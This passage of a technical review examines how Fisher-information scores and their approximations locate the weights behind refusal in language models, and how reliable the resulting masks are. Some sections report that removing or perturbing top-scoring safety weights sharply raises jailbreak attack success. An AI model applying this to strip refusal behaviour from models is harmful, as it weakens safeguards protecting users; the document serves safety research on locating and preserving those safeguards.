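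The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights, and random changes to the weights can hide the resulting error. If the changes are independent across weights and average to zero, the cross terms cancel on average and the diagonal formula gives the right expected increase in loss, to second order. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their Fisher scores with random noise, so if their noise was independent across weights, the test could not have detected the missing interactions. Fine-tuning is more likely to expose the error, because it tends to push weights with similar effects in a coordinated way.

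Once someone has a particular change in mind, no approximation of the matrix is necessary. $F$ is an average of outer products of gradients, so

$$\Delta^\top F\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[(g^\top\Delta)^2\right]$$

The full Fisher estimate of a planned change's effect is the average, over examples, of the squared dot product between the change and each example's gradient. It requires one gradient per example and includes every interaction between weights, even across layers. *LSVD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation with empirical gradients to estimate the effect of removing one component of a weight matrix in a vision-language model. A safety researcher could check a mask by comparing the full estimate for the planned edit with the diagonal prediction. The approximations are for the earlier search, when there are too many possible changes to try each one.

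### Changing the units of a weight

A Fisher score also depends on the scale of a weight, which can change without changing the function the network computes. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the bias and all the weights entering the unit by 10 makes its output 10 times larger. Dividing all the weights leaving the unit by 10 cancels this change, so the network's output stays the same for every input.

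The scores do change. Write $w'=10w$ for an incoming weight and $v'=v/10$ for an outgoing one. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial w'}=\frac1{10}\,\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{\partial\log p}{\partial v'}=10\,\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial v}$$

Squaring these slopes makes the incoming scores 100 times smaller and the outgoing scores 100 times larger. If every score started at 1 and a mask includes only weights that score above 10, the mask contains none of these weights before the rescaling. Afterward, it contains all the outgoing weights but none of the incoming ones, although the two networks behave identically.

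Current language models rarely use ReLU, but most have other weights that can be rescaled in the same way. In attention, multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged. The same is true of the "up" and "down" matrices in the gated feed-forward layers that many models use, where each hidden unit can have its own factor. Comparing weights only within one matrix therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favors scales at which the incoming and outgoing weights have similar norms, so the weights in a trained model are probably less unbalanced than those in the example.

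Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, give the general rule for a change of parameters from $\theta$ to $\zeta$:

$$F_\zeta=\left(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\zeta}\right)^{\!\top}F_\theta\,\left(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\zeta}\right)$$

They note that the empirical Fisher follows this rule too. The rule preserves the predicted divergence because the weight change that produces a given change in the function is rescaled in the opposite direction. For the same reason, Martens can describe natural gradient descent as invariant to the choice of parameters when its steps are very small. Rescaling becomes a problem when someone compares the raw scores of different weights.

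Multiplying the score by the squared weight removes the dependence on units. For the incoming weight, $(F/100)\times(10w)^2=Fw^2$, and the factors cancel for the outgoing weight too. The product is twice the divergence that the quadratic formula predicts for deleting the weight. SNIP scores are also unaffected, since each multiplies a weight by its own gradient. The Wanda scores of the incoming weights rise tenfold, but their order stays the same. A ratio of two Fisher scores for the same weight, such as the one Foster and colleagues use for unlearning, is also unchanged because the factor of 100 cancels.

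Ranking weights across layers by raw Fisher score mixes their effect on behavior with their scale. For deletion, $F_{ii}\theta_i^2$ is the natural replacement. It is less suitable for predicting damage from fine-tuning, because a weight near zero gets a low value even if training could move it far. For fine-tuning, the more relevant quantity is $F_{ii}$ times the squared change the weight is likely to undergo, which depends on the optimizer and the data.

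Scores also differ between layers for other reasons. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* reports that in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the largest exact scores are in the middle layers and many scores in the embeddings are zero. The embeddings store one vector per token, and the zeros belong to tokens that never appeared in the inputs. Those weights would matter for any prompt that used those tokens.

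### Deriving K-FAC from the layer gradient

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 as a way to make natural gradient descent affordable. It starts from a fact about how layers work. Let a layer turn its input activations $a$ into outputs $s=Wa$, and let $g=\nabla_s\log p$ be the gradient with respect to those outputs. For a single position, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W\log p = g\,a^\top$$

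so the slope for weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i a_j$, the gradient at its output times the activation at its input. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out in comparing its own method with K-FAC, this structure is exact. The Fisher entry for weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is therefore the average of a product of four numbers, and K-FAC splits that average in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\,g_k a_l]\approx\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]$$

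In matrix form,

$$F_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The choice of labels affects only $S$, since the activations on a given text are the same whichever label the researcher uses to compute the gradient.

The split is valid if products of activations are independent of products of output gradients. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a review of optimization methods, recounts Martens and Grosse's argument that the error is small when the activations and gradients are jointly close to Gaussian. They may be far from Gaussian for behavior that depends on rare features. Suppose that 10% of prompts are harmful, and that an activation and an output gradient both equal 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others. The exact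 score of the weight connecting them is 0.1, but K-FAC gives $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, which is ten times too low. If the gradient is instead 1 only on the harmless prompts, the exact score is 0 and K-FAC gives $0.1\times0.9=0.09$.

Using only harmful prompts removes this error, because both numbers are then always 1. A milder version could persist if, for example, some features respond only to requests about drugs and others only to requests about hacking.

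The second assumption is that token positions are independent. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a whole text is a sum, $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$. The outer product of this gradient with itself includes terms that pair different positions. K-FAC, as usually applied to language models, drops those terms and treats each position as a separate example. For instance, Merullo and colleagues average $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over about 20 million tokens of training text.

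Drawing labels from the model cancels the cross terms between the log-probabilities of different output tokens, but it does not justify treating positions as unrelated, because one output token can depend on a weight through many earlier positions at once. If a weight raises the log-probability of a refusal token with a slope of 1 through each of 50 positions, the total slope is 50 and its square is 2,500. Treating the positions as unrelated means squaring each slope before adding, which gives only 50.

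K-FAC usually includes the block-diagonal approximation too. *Towards Guided Descent* reports Martens and Grosse's finding that the inverse of the Fisher matrix has a strong block-diagonal or near-block-diagonal structure even when the Fisher matrix itself doesn't. This is a good reason to use the approximation in natural gradient descent, which uses the inverse. But estimating how much a weight change would damage refusal uses the matrix itself, which can have large entries between distant layers even if its inverse has almost none.

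### Directions instead of single weights

The factors are small enough to split into eigenvectors, directions that a matrix stretches without turning. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then the outer product $u_iv_j^\top$ is an eigenvector of the whole K-FAC block, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i\mu_j$. It is a matrix of the same shape as $W$. Adding $\varepsilon\,u_iv_j^\top$ to the weights changes the layer's output by

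$$\varepsilon\,(v_j^\top a)\,u_i$$

so the change measures how strongly the input points along $v_j$ and writes the result along $u_i$. K-FAC predicts a divergence of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_i\mu_j$.

A 4096 by 4096 layer has as many of these directions as it has weights, and scoring the directions reveals differences that single-weight scores miss. For example, the two coupled weights from earlier both score 1, but their matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.99 for the direction in which both weights rise together and 0.01 for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. An editor could change the weights freely along the second direction without changing them along the first.

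The drawback is that a direction generally involves every weight in the matrix, so freezing selected weights can't protect it. *CrispEdit* instead rotates each update into the eigenvector coordinates, removes the high-curvature components and rotates it back. Localization then means that a behavior depends on a limited set of directions, even if they involve all the weights.

The directions K-FAC identifies also depend on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the K-FAC factors. K-FAC still predicts the same divergence for the same change in the function, but the eigenvectors and the order of their eigenvalues can change.

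### Correcting the eigenvalues

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the sensitivity along each one directly. It replaces $\lambda_i\mu_j$ with

$$s_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(u_i^\top(\nabla_W\log p)\,v_j\right)^2\right]$$

the average squared slope along the direction $u_iv_j^\top$. This is the same calculation as an ordinary Fisher score, carried out in rotated coordinates. In the example with 10% harmful prompts, it restores the exact score of 0.1. It adds one number per direction, which brings the total for a 4096 by 4096 layer to about 50 million.

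The correction can't fix errors in the eigenvectors. If the most sensitive direction of the true block is not a simple outer product, EK-FAC spreads it over several directions that are. EK-FAC also leaves out interactions between layers. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which uses EK-FAC to estimate the joint effect of groups of training examples, describes it as treating curvature across layers as zero.

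### How large the errors are

Wang and colleagues measured the error in K-FAC's estimate of overall sensitivity in LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. For each attention head's query weights, they divided the sum of the diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher by the same sum for K-FAC. This ratio equals the true average sensitivity to a random weight change divided by K-FAC's estimate of it. Some heads had ratios near 1, but others in several layers had ratios above 2 and approaching 3, and ratios often differed between heads in the same layer. A ratio above 1 suggests that large activations and large gradients tend to occur together, although correlations between token positions could also contribute.

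A threefold error matters little when comparing directions within one head, because it multiplies all their scores, but it can reorder directions from different heads or layers. Wang and colleagues therefore use K-FAC to find the directions within each head, then score them with empirical gradients before ranking them across the model. EK-FAC's correction does much the same thing, and makes this ratio exactly 1 if both calculations use the same gradients.

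Research on influence functions breaks down the approximation error in more detail. An influence function estimates how a model's predictions would change if it had trained without a particular example, and computing it requires the inverse of the Hessian. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits in 8 by 8 pixel images, keeping the networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They then moved from the Hessian to K-FAC one approximation at a time, first replacing the Hessian with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for these classifiers. The table gives each step's share of the total error in an eight-layer network.

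| Approximation step | 10 epochs (%) | 100 epochs (%) | 1,000 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Fisher | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| Fisher to one block per layer | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| Full blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 |

Most of the error came from factoring the blocks, and in the two shorter runs more than half came from K-FAC's eigenvalues alone. EK-FAC corrects those eigenvalues, so the correction looks well worth the storage it needs.

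Hong and colleagues also checked the influence estimates against what happened when they retrained the networks on random halves of the data. Better approximations generally gave better estimates, but the size of an error in the matrix was a poor guide to how much it harmed the estimates. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the interactions between layers caused only 8% of the error in the matrix but 47% of the total loss in estimate quality. In deeper networks, these interactions were much stronger and K-FAC's eigenvectors matched the true ones less well. Both trends are a concern for large language models, which have dozens of transformer blocks, each with several weight matrices.

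These results may not carry over directly to maps of refusal, because the networks were tiny and had no attention. The error measure also involved an inverse, which a search for safety-relevant weights does not require.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports better influence estimates from EK-FAC than from K-FAC. EK-FAC did worse on convolutional networks than on fully connected ones, possibly because a convolution applies the same weights at many positions in an image, much as a transformer applies them at every token. The paper's own method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC and refines the result iteratively. This is practical for multiplying the inverse matrix by a particular vector, but it does not produce a map of all the weights.

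A crude approximation can still be good enough for deciding which directions are safe to change as a group, which is easier than ranking the few that matter most. *CrispEdit* tests several curvature estimates on LeNet-5, a small image classifier trained first on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. During the second stage, the researchers allowed only updates that were harmless to digit recognition according to the estimate being tested. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave a trade-off between old and new accuracy close to that of the exact Gauss-Newton matrix. A method that used only the activations, ignoring the output gradients, did clearly worse.

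### Noise from a limited sample

Even a researcher who wants only the diagonal has to estimate it from a limited number of prompts and labels. Soen and Sun split the resulting variance into two parts. With $N$ prompts and $m$ sampled labels for each,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F_{ii})=\frac1N\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big(F_{ii}(x)\big)+\frac1{Nm}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[V_i(x)\big]$$

where $F_{ii}(x)$ is the exact score on one prompt and $V_i(x)$ is the variance from drawing a single label for it. More labels per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

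Soen and Sun observe that the second term disappears as the model's output becomes certain. In the one-weight refusal model, the standard deviation of a single draw does fall, from 0.098 at 99% refusal to 0.032 at 99.9%. But the score falls faster, so the standard deviation rises relative to the score, from about 10 times to about 32 times. This relative noise is what matters when deciding whether a weight belongs in a mask.

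The noise also varies between layers. Soen and Sun trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits and drew 5,000 labels for a test image. The usual estimator, which squares first derivatives, had its largest variance in the last layer. An alternative based on second derivatives was noisier in the first three layers but had no label noise in the last, because the second derivative there is the same for every label. A researcher who samples labels for the whole network therefore adds avoidable noise to the last layer, where the exact value is easy to compute.

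*Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* proposes an estimator that avoids drawing labels altogether. It attaches a random sign $\xi_{xy}=\pm1$ to every possible label $y$ of every input $x$ and forms the sum

$$h=\sum_x\sum_y\sqrt{p_\theta(y|x)}\;\xi_{xy}\,\log p_\theta(y|x)$$

with the square root held constant during differentiation. One backward pass gives the gradient of $h$. When each entry is squared, the cross terms cancel on average because the signs are independent, and what remains is the true Fisher score summed over the inputs. The standard deviation is at most $\sqrt2$ times the score for one batch, and averaging over batches reduces it.

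For a firm refusal, with $p=0.99$, the true score is 0.0099. Drawing a label gives an estimate of either 0.0001 or 0.98, while the random-sign estimator gives either 0.0079 or 0.0119.

The paper compares this estimator with the empirical Fisher on six classifiers, using 8,192 inputs per classifier and computing the exact diagonal as a reference. The figures are average errors, expressed as multiples of the true score.

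| Model and task | Empirical Fisher | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment (fine-tuned) | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT, topic (new output layer) | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| RoBERTa-base, inference between sentences (fine-tuned) | 53.9 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, images (new output layer) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| EfficientNet-B0, images (new output layer) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Wav2Vec2, speech (new output layer) | 56.8 | 0.17 |

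The random-sign estimator was more accurate than the other method in every row and took about the same time. Weights with tiny true scores may contribute a lot to the errors above 50, because dividing by a tiny number inflates the ratio. The ranking of the high-scoring weights could therefore be better than it appears from these averages.

On a language model, one backward pass of this kind would cover every vocabulary entry at every position of a text. The bound on its noise does not depend on the number of labels, although the largest test had only 100 labels. The pass would include the first token of a compliant answer even if the model almost never chose it. It would not cover the rest of that answer, because that requires text the model has written. It also does not reduce the variation from one prompt to the next, which is the first term in Soen and Sun's formula.

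## Choosing the prompts and separating safety from general ability

Scores vary from one set of prompts to another partly because of sampling error, but also because the chosen requests and answers determine what "refusal" means in the resulting map.

### Which requests, which answers and how many

Wei and colleagues built their safety data from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. They gave 420 of these to Llama-2-7B-chat, kept the refusals, and made two datasets. One contains the complete refusals and averages 176 tokens per sequence. The other contains only the opening words of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", and averages 49 tokens per sequence. They averaged each importance score over 128 request-answer pairs.

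Longer answers can change which weights score highest. When the labels come from the model, each token of the answer adds to a weight's Fisher score on average. Suppose one weight affects the decision to refuse and adds 1 to its score at each of the first 10 tokens, while another affects only the phrasing and adds 0.2 at each of the next 127. Over the full answer they score 10 and 25.4, so the phrasing weight ranks higher. If the answer is only the first 10 tokens, the phrasing weight scores zero. Dataset labels could increase the phrasing weight's lead in a firmly aligned model, because the opening of a refusal is probably its most predictable part and so has the smallest gradients.

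With SNIP scores, short and full answers gave similar results when Wei and colleagues also filtered out weights that scored high on ordinary instructions. When they deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores without this filter, short answers led to larger changes in the attack success rate under adversarial prompts and decoding. The filter may have removed many of the phrasing-related weights that full answers bring in.

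The number of examples needed depends on how often they use a given weight. If a weight matters for only 1 request in 50, a sample of 128 will contain about 2.6 such requests on average, and 7.5% of samples will contain none. The weight's score will vary by about 60% from sample to sample. With 1,024 requests, the variation falls to about 22%. An estimate from a small sample can therefore identify weights that every refusal uses but miss those specific to one kind of harm.

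*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), an audit of methods for selecting neurons, compares sample sizes from 8 to 128 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 10% of neurons masked, perplexity for integrated gradients, an attribution method, stayed between 19.3 and 19.7 as the sample grew from 8 to 32. For layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, perplexity ranged from 124 to 226 across all sample sizes and did not steadily improve with more data. A sample size that is adequate for one method may therefore be inadequate for another. Similar perplexity across samples also doesn't establish that a method selected the same neurons each time.

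### Removing weights that serve general ability

Wei and colleagues found that deleting the top safety weights without a filter badly damaged general ability. They therefore computed a second set of scores on utility data and took a set difference:

$$S(p,q)=S^{s}(q)\setminus S^{u}(p)$$

Here $S^{s}(q)$ is the top $q$% of weights on the safety data and $S^{u}(p)$ is the top $p$% on the utility data. They ranked weights within each row of a matrix, so each weight was compared only with others that feed the same output. In Llama-2-7B-chat, with both thresholds at 5%, the set difference contained 2.41% of the weights. So slightly more than half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, compared with 5% if the two sets were unrelated. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

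The alternative is to divide one score by the other and keep weights whose ratio exceeds a threshold:

$$\frac{F_{ii}^{\text{safety}}}{F_{ii}^{\text{utility}}}>\alpha$$

Foster and colleagues use this kind of comparison for unlearning, with the forget set replacing the safety data. The two filters can select quite different weights. In the invented example below, a weight is in the top group for a dataset if its score on that dataset is above 10, and the ratio filter requires a ratio above 10.

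| Weight | Safety score | Utility score | Ratio | In the set difference? | Passes the ratio test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | No | Yes |
| C | 11 | 9 | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | No | Yes |

The set difference discards weight B, which is far more sensitive on refusals than on ordinary text, and keeps C, which is about equally sensitive on both. The ratio correctly ranks B above C, but it also selects D, which has almost no effect on anything. The ratio is also unreliable when utility scores are tiny. An embedding weight for a token that never appears in the utility data has a utility score of zero, so its ratio is infinite if the token appears in just one harmful request. Requiring a minimum safety score as well as a high ratio would exclude D, but not the embedding weight if its safety score is large.

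The filters also respond differently to changes of scale. Rescaling a hidden unit can change masks based on raw Fisher scores, but it doesn't change the ratio. The set difference uses only ranks, so it stays the same if every safety score falls by the same factor, while the ratio falls by that factor too. This could matter when the labels are firm refusals. If they make every safety score ten times smaller, a weight reaches a fixed $\alpha$ only if its ratio would otherwise have been at least $10\alpha$.

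Either filter can remove an ability only if the utility data exercise it. Wei and colleagues used Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and left out pairs that contained sensitive phrases. Because the comparison included so little dangerous material, a weight that helps the model understand talk about drugs, or merely write "I cannot", could be mistaken for a safety weight.

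More closely matched utility data would address both problems. Harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?", would help exclude weights that respond to alarming words. Refusals with an innocent reason, such as a missing attachment, would help exclude weights that produce the wording of a refusal. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo and colleagues instead combine refused harmful requests and answered benign ones in a single set of 500 pairs and compute the empirical Fisher on that set. A weight can score high because of either kind of pair, so the score does not distinguish weights involved in refusing from those involved in helping.

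### How much masks from different datasets overlap

Li and colleagues tested four published methods against their convergent identifiability criterion, which requires different safety datasets to lead to the same region. The first method scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda. SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of a weight matrix by how much the model's internal representation changes without them, and keeps those that rank high on every harmful request. NLSR trains a LoRA addition that makes the model safer and selects its largest weights. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

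Each method used ten datasets, each covering several kinds of harm. One came from the method's original paper (AdvBench for SNIP and Wanda), and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions. Each SNIP or Wanda dataset had 128 requests paired with short refusals, while SafeNeuron used 200 requests and NLSR used 2,000. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, plus Gemma and Phi for SafeLayer.

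They measured agreement between the ten masks by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in all ten masks divided by the number in at least one. They then removed the weights that the same method selected on utility data and measured the IoU again.

| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten masks | IoU after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
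| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several thresholds. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the SNIP overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. NLSR's overlap was 0.01 on Mistral and 0.39 and 0.45 on the other two models. Low overlap is harder to interpret for NLSR because different pairs of LoRA matrices can have the same product, and therefore the same effect on the model.

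SafeLayer is missing from the table because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its final step. On all ten datasets, the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts began to diverge in about the same middle layers. But when Li and colleagues scaled groups of layers to locate the boundary precisely, the results depended on the dataset, and Llama 2 showed several peaks. The approximate location of such layers may therefore be reproducible even when their exact boundaries are not.

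These overlaps are far above chance. Two random masks that each contain a fraction $q$ of the weights have an expected IoU of about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

which is 0.005 for 1% masks. For ten random masks it is about $q^{10}/\left(1-(1-q)^{10}\right)$, or roughly $10^{-19}$ when $q$ is 1%. Larger masks overlap more by chance. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, attribution methods and simpler baselines reached an IoU of at most 0.29 when each selected 30% of neurons. Chance alone would give two such masks an IoU of 0.18, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same figure for ten 1% masks.

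Requiring all ten masks to agree also makes the overlap look worse than comparing two would. Since the masks are the same size, an IoU of 0.29 means that the weights common to all ten make up between 31% of each mask (if the rest each appear in nine masks) and 80% (if the rest each appear in only one). For Wanda's IoU of 0.57, the range is 60% to 93%. Some weights are clearly important on every dataset, but a fixed region would give an IoU close to 1, well above even Wanda's.

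Much of the agreement between datasets came from weights that also serve general ability. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the top 2% of utility weights lowered the IoU of the 1% masks from 0.29 to 0.18. The IoU fell because the weights common to the masks survived this filter at only about 62% of the rate for all weights in any mask. The datasets agreed least on the weights that best fit the idea of a safety region, those that matter for refusal and little else.

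### Sampling error and differences in content

Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap stabilizes as more datasets are added, using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with utility neurons removed. They started with the original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one at a time. The ninth sample reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last reduced the overlap by 23.7%. The nine samples were almost identical in meaning by a text-embedding measure, while the original dataset was slightly different. A mask can therefore appear stable only because every sample comes from the same source.

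The two orders also give a rough idea of how much disagreement remains within one source. Both end at the same ten-way overlap, 0.19. If the percentages are relative reductions, as elsewhere in the paper, the nine similar datasets had an overlap of about 0.25 without the original. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore arose among datasets with nearly the same content. Sampling error could explain much of it, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the test with larger samples.

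Datasets with more similar requests also generally had more similar masks. The tests of SNIP and Wanda used five datasets, each covering one category of harm (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking or violence). Across pairs of these datasets, the correlations between request similarity and mask similarity were 0.51 to 0.77. The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because five datasets make only ten pairs and each dataset appears in four of them. The correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, 0.51 to 0.55, were not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, with twelve categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

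Li and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of a stable region. The parts of the model that produce refusals may be widely distributed and vary with the input. A safety region may exist but have no precise boundary, so weights near the threshold would enter one mask and miss another. Or other neurons may take over when researchers freeze the ones a mask identifies.

### Why an unstable mask can still work

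Despite the low overlap, Li and colleagues do not dispute that these methods can work. More than one mask can be useful. Suppose that refusal depends on 1,000 interchangeable weights and fails if any 400 of them are removed. Two teams that each find a random 500 will share about 250, for an IoU of about one third, yet either team can break refusal by removing the weights in its mask.

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* provides evidence that masks can transfer between datasets in this way. The researchers scored weights on AdvBench, added random noise to the highest-scoring 1%, and measured attack success on two other datasets of harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

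| Weights that received noise | Attack success on HarmBench (%) | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 30.5 |
| Random | 15.6 | 31.6 |
| Largest absolute gradient | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| Top Wanda scores | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| Top SNIP scores | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Top scores from the paper's own method | 59.1 | 67.5 |

Every scoring method beat random selection on unseen requests. The absolute gradient is the closest of these to a Fisher score, although it lets gradients of opposite sign cancel before taking the absolute value. On Qwen2.5-14B-base, which had no explicit safety training, noise in the top SNIP weights raised attack success on HarmBench only from 55.1% to 56.0%. The experiment shows that a mask from one dataset can affect refusals on another, but it does not test whether the other dataset would have produced the same mask.

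### Whether Fisher masks would be more stable

Li and colleagues did not test Fisher scores. Their SNIP results are the most relevant, because SNIP and the empirical Fisher start from the same gradients. For a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ on each example, the SNIP score is $|w|\,\mathbb{E}|g|$ and the empirical Fisher score is $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. Since the average of a square is never less than the square of the average,

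$$\left(|w|\,\mathbb{E}|g|\right)^2\le w^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$$

The two sides are equal if the gradient has the same size on every example. SNIP then ranks weights in the same order as $F_{ii}\theta_i^2$, the version of the Fisher score suited to deletion, and the masks would be equally stable.

Real gradients vary between examples, and squaring gives the largest ones more influence. For example, one weight might have a slope of 0.5 on each of 100 prompts, while another of equal size has a slope of 10 on a single prompt and zero on the rest. The first weight's SNIP score is five times the second's, but the second's Fisher score is four times the first's. If the next sample omits that single prompt, the second weight's score falls to zero. This is a reason to expect Fisher masks to depend more on the sample than SNIP masks do.

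The raw Fisher score also leaves out the size of the weight. Weight size is the same for every dataset, so including it tends to make masks more alike, which may be part of why Wanda masks overlapped so much. Another likely reason is that Wanda was computed from activations on the answers, and the refusals were nearly uniform. But differences in scale between hidden units also persist across datasets and affect raw Fisher scores, so they could make Fisher masks look stable for reasons unrelated to safety. Judging from the formulas alone, Fisher masks are unlikely to be much more stable than SNIP masks for reasons that are related to safety.

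No published work appears to measure how much Fisher masks for refusal overlap across different prompts, random seeds and sample sizes. *SafeAnchor* tests how sample size affects its protection of safety during fine-tuning, but does not measure mask overlap. The closest direct test, in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021), used ordinary language tasks. Fine-tuning only the 0.5% of BERT-Large's weights with the highest empirical Fisher scores gave an average score of 82.6 on the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, compared with 82.5 for training every weight and 76.8 for training a random 0.5%.

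Sung and colleagues found that 32 examples were enough to build a mask that achieved the best performance. They measured how well the model learned the tasks, but not whether different samples selected the same weights. Training can adjust whichever weights the mask makes available, so several different masks may work equally well. When Fisher information is used to map refusal, no later training compensates for a poor choice of weights.

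A fairly simple experiment is missing. Researchers could compute Fisher masks on separate samples from one source and on samples from several sources, then repeat the comparison with larger samples. If overlap within a source approached 1 as the samples grew, but overlap between sources leveled off well below 1, the remaining disagreement would come from the content of the prompts. If overlap stayed low even within one source, label noise or many nearly tied scores would be a more likely cause.

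## Using Fisher scores to select weights for unlearning

A mask that changes from sample to sample may still be good enough for unlearning, where developers mainly want the model to lose what it learned from the forget set and keep everything else. Some methods use Fisher scores to shrink weights directly, and others use them to guide further training. Both compare a weight's score on the forget set with its score on other data.

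### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues designed their method, selective synaptic dampening, to work without any further training:

1. Compute each weight's Fisher score on the forget set, $F^{f}_i$, and on the full training set, $F^{D}_i$.
2. Select the weight if $F^{f}_i>\alpha F^{D}_i$.
3. Multiply each selected weight by $\beta_i=\min(\lambda F^{D}_i/F^{f}_i,\;1)$.

For a ResNet-18 classifier on the CIFAR image datasets, the method uses a threshold $\alpha$ of 10 and a dampening constant $\lambda$ of 1. A weight that scores 0.05 on the forget set and 0.002 on the full data has a ratio of 25, so the method multiplies it by 0.04. If its full-data score were 0.006, the ratio would be 8.3, below the threshold, and the weight would keep its value.

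The outcomes differ so much because the rule changes abruptly at the threshold. Foster and colleagues introduced dampening so that borderline weights would not be treated the same as extreme ones. But with these settings, every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value. For face recognition they used $\alpha=50$ and $\lambda=0.1$, which removes at least 99.8%. The method therefore comes close to deleting the selected weights, and whether a weight passes the threshold matters most.

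Noise in a small denominator can easily change whether the method selects a weight. Suppose a weight's true full-data score is 0.006, and all of it comes from 1% of examples, each with a squared slope of 0.6. The method wrongly selects the weight if the estimated score falls below 0.005. That happens 37% of the time with a sample of 100 examples, 33% with 1,000 and about 5% with 10,000. Foster and colleagues could use the whole training set, but someone working on a language model usually has to use a sample.

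Using the full data instead of the retain set means that a developer can compute the denominator once and then discard the training data. It also changes the threshold. If the forget set is a share $\rho$ of the training data, then $F^{D}=\rho F^{f}+(1-\rho)F^{r}$, where $F^{r}$ is the retain-set score. The selection rule becomes

$$\frac{F^{f}_i}{F^{r}_i}>\frac{\alpha(1-\rho)}{1-\alpha\rho}$$

With $\alpha=10$, a weight is selected only if its forget-to-retain ratio exceeds 11 when the forget set is 1% of the data, or 19 when it is 5%. At 10%, no weight can be selected. Foster and colleagues assume that the forget set is small and leave larger forget sets to future work.

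They judged success by comparing the dampened model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. They measured accuracy and ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. These are the results for ResNet-18.

| Images to forget | Model | Accuracy on them (%) | Identified as training data (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
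|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, a whole class | Original | 80.9 | 93.4 | 76.3 |
| | Retrained | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.8 |
| | Dampened | 0.0 | 2.2 | 74.5 |
| Sea, part of a broader class | Original | 96.3 | 90.8 | 82.4 |
| | Retrained | 91.5 | 52.1 | 81.3 |
| | Dampened | 75.4 | 21.8 | 81.7 |
| 100 random images | Original | 95.3 | 75.8 | 90.7 |
| | Retrained | 94.1 | 74.2 | 91.5 |
| | Dampened | 93.6 | 72.7 | 88.7 |

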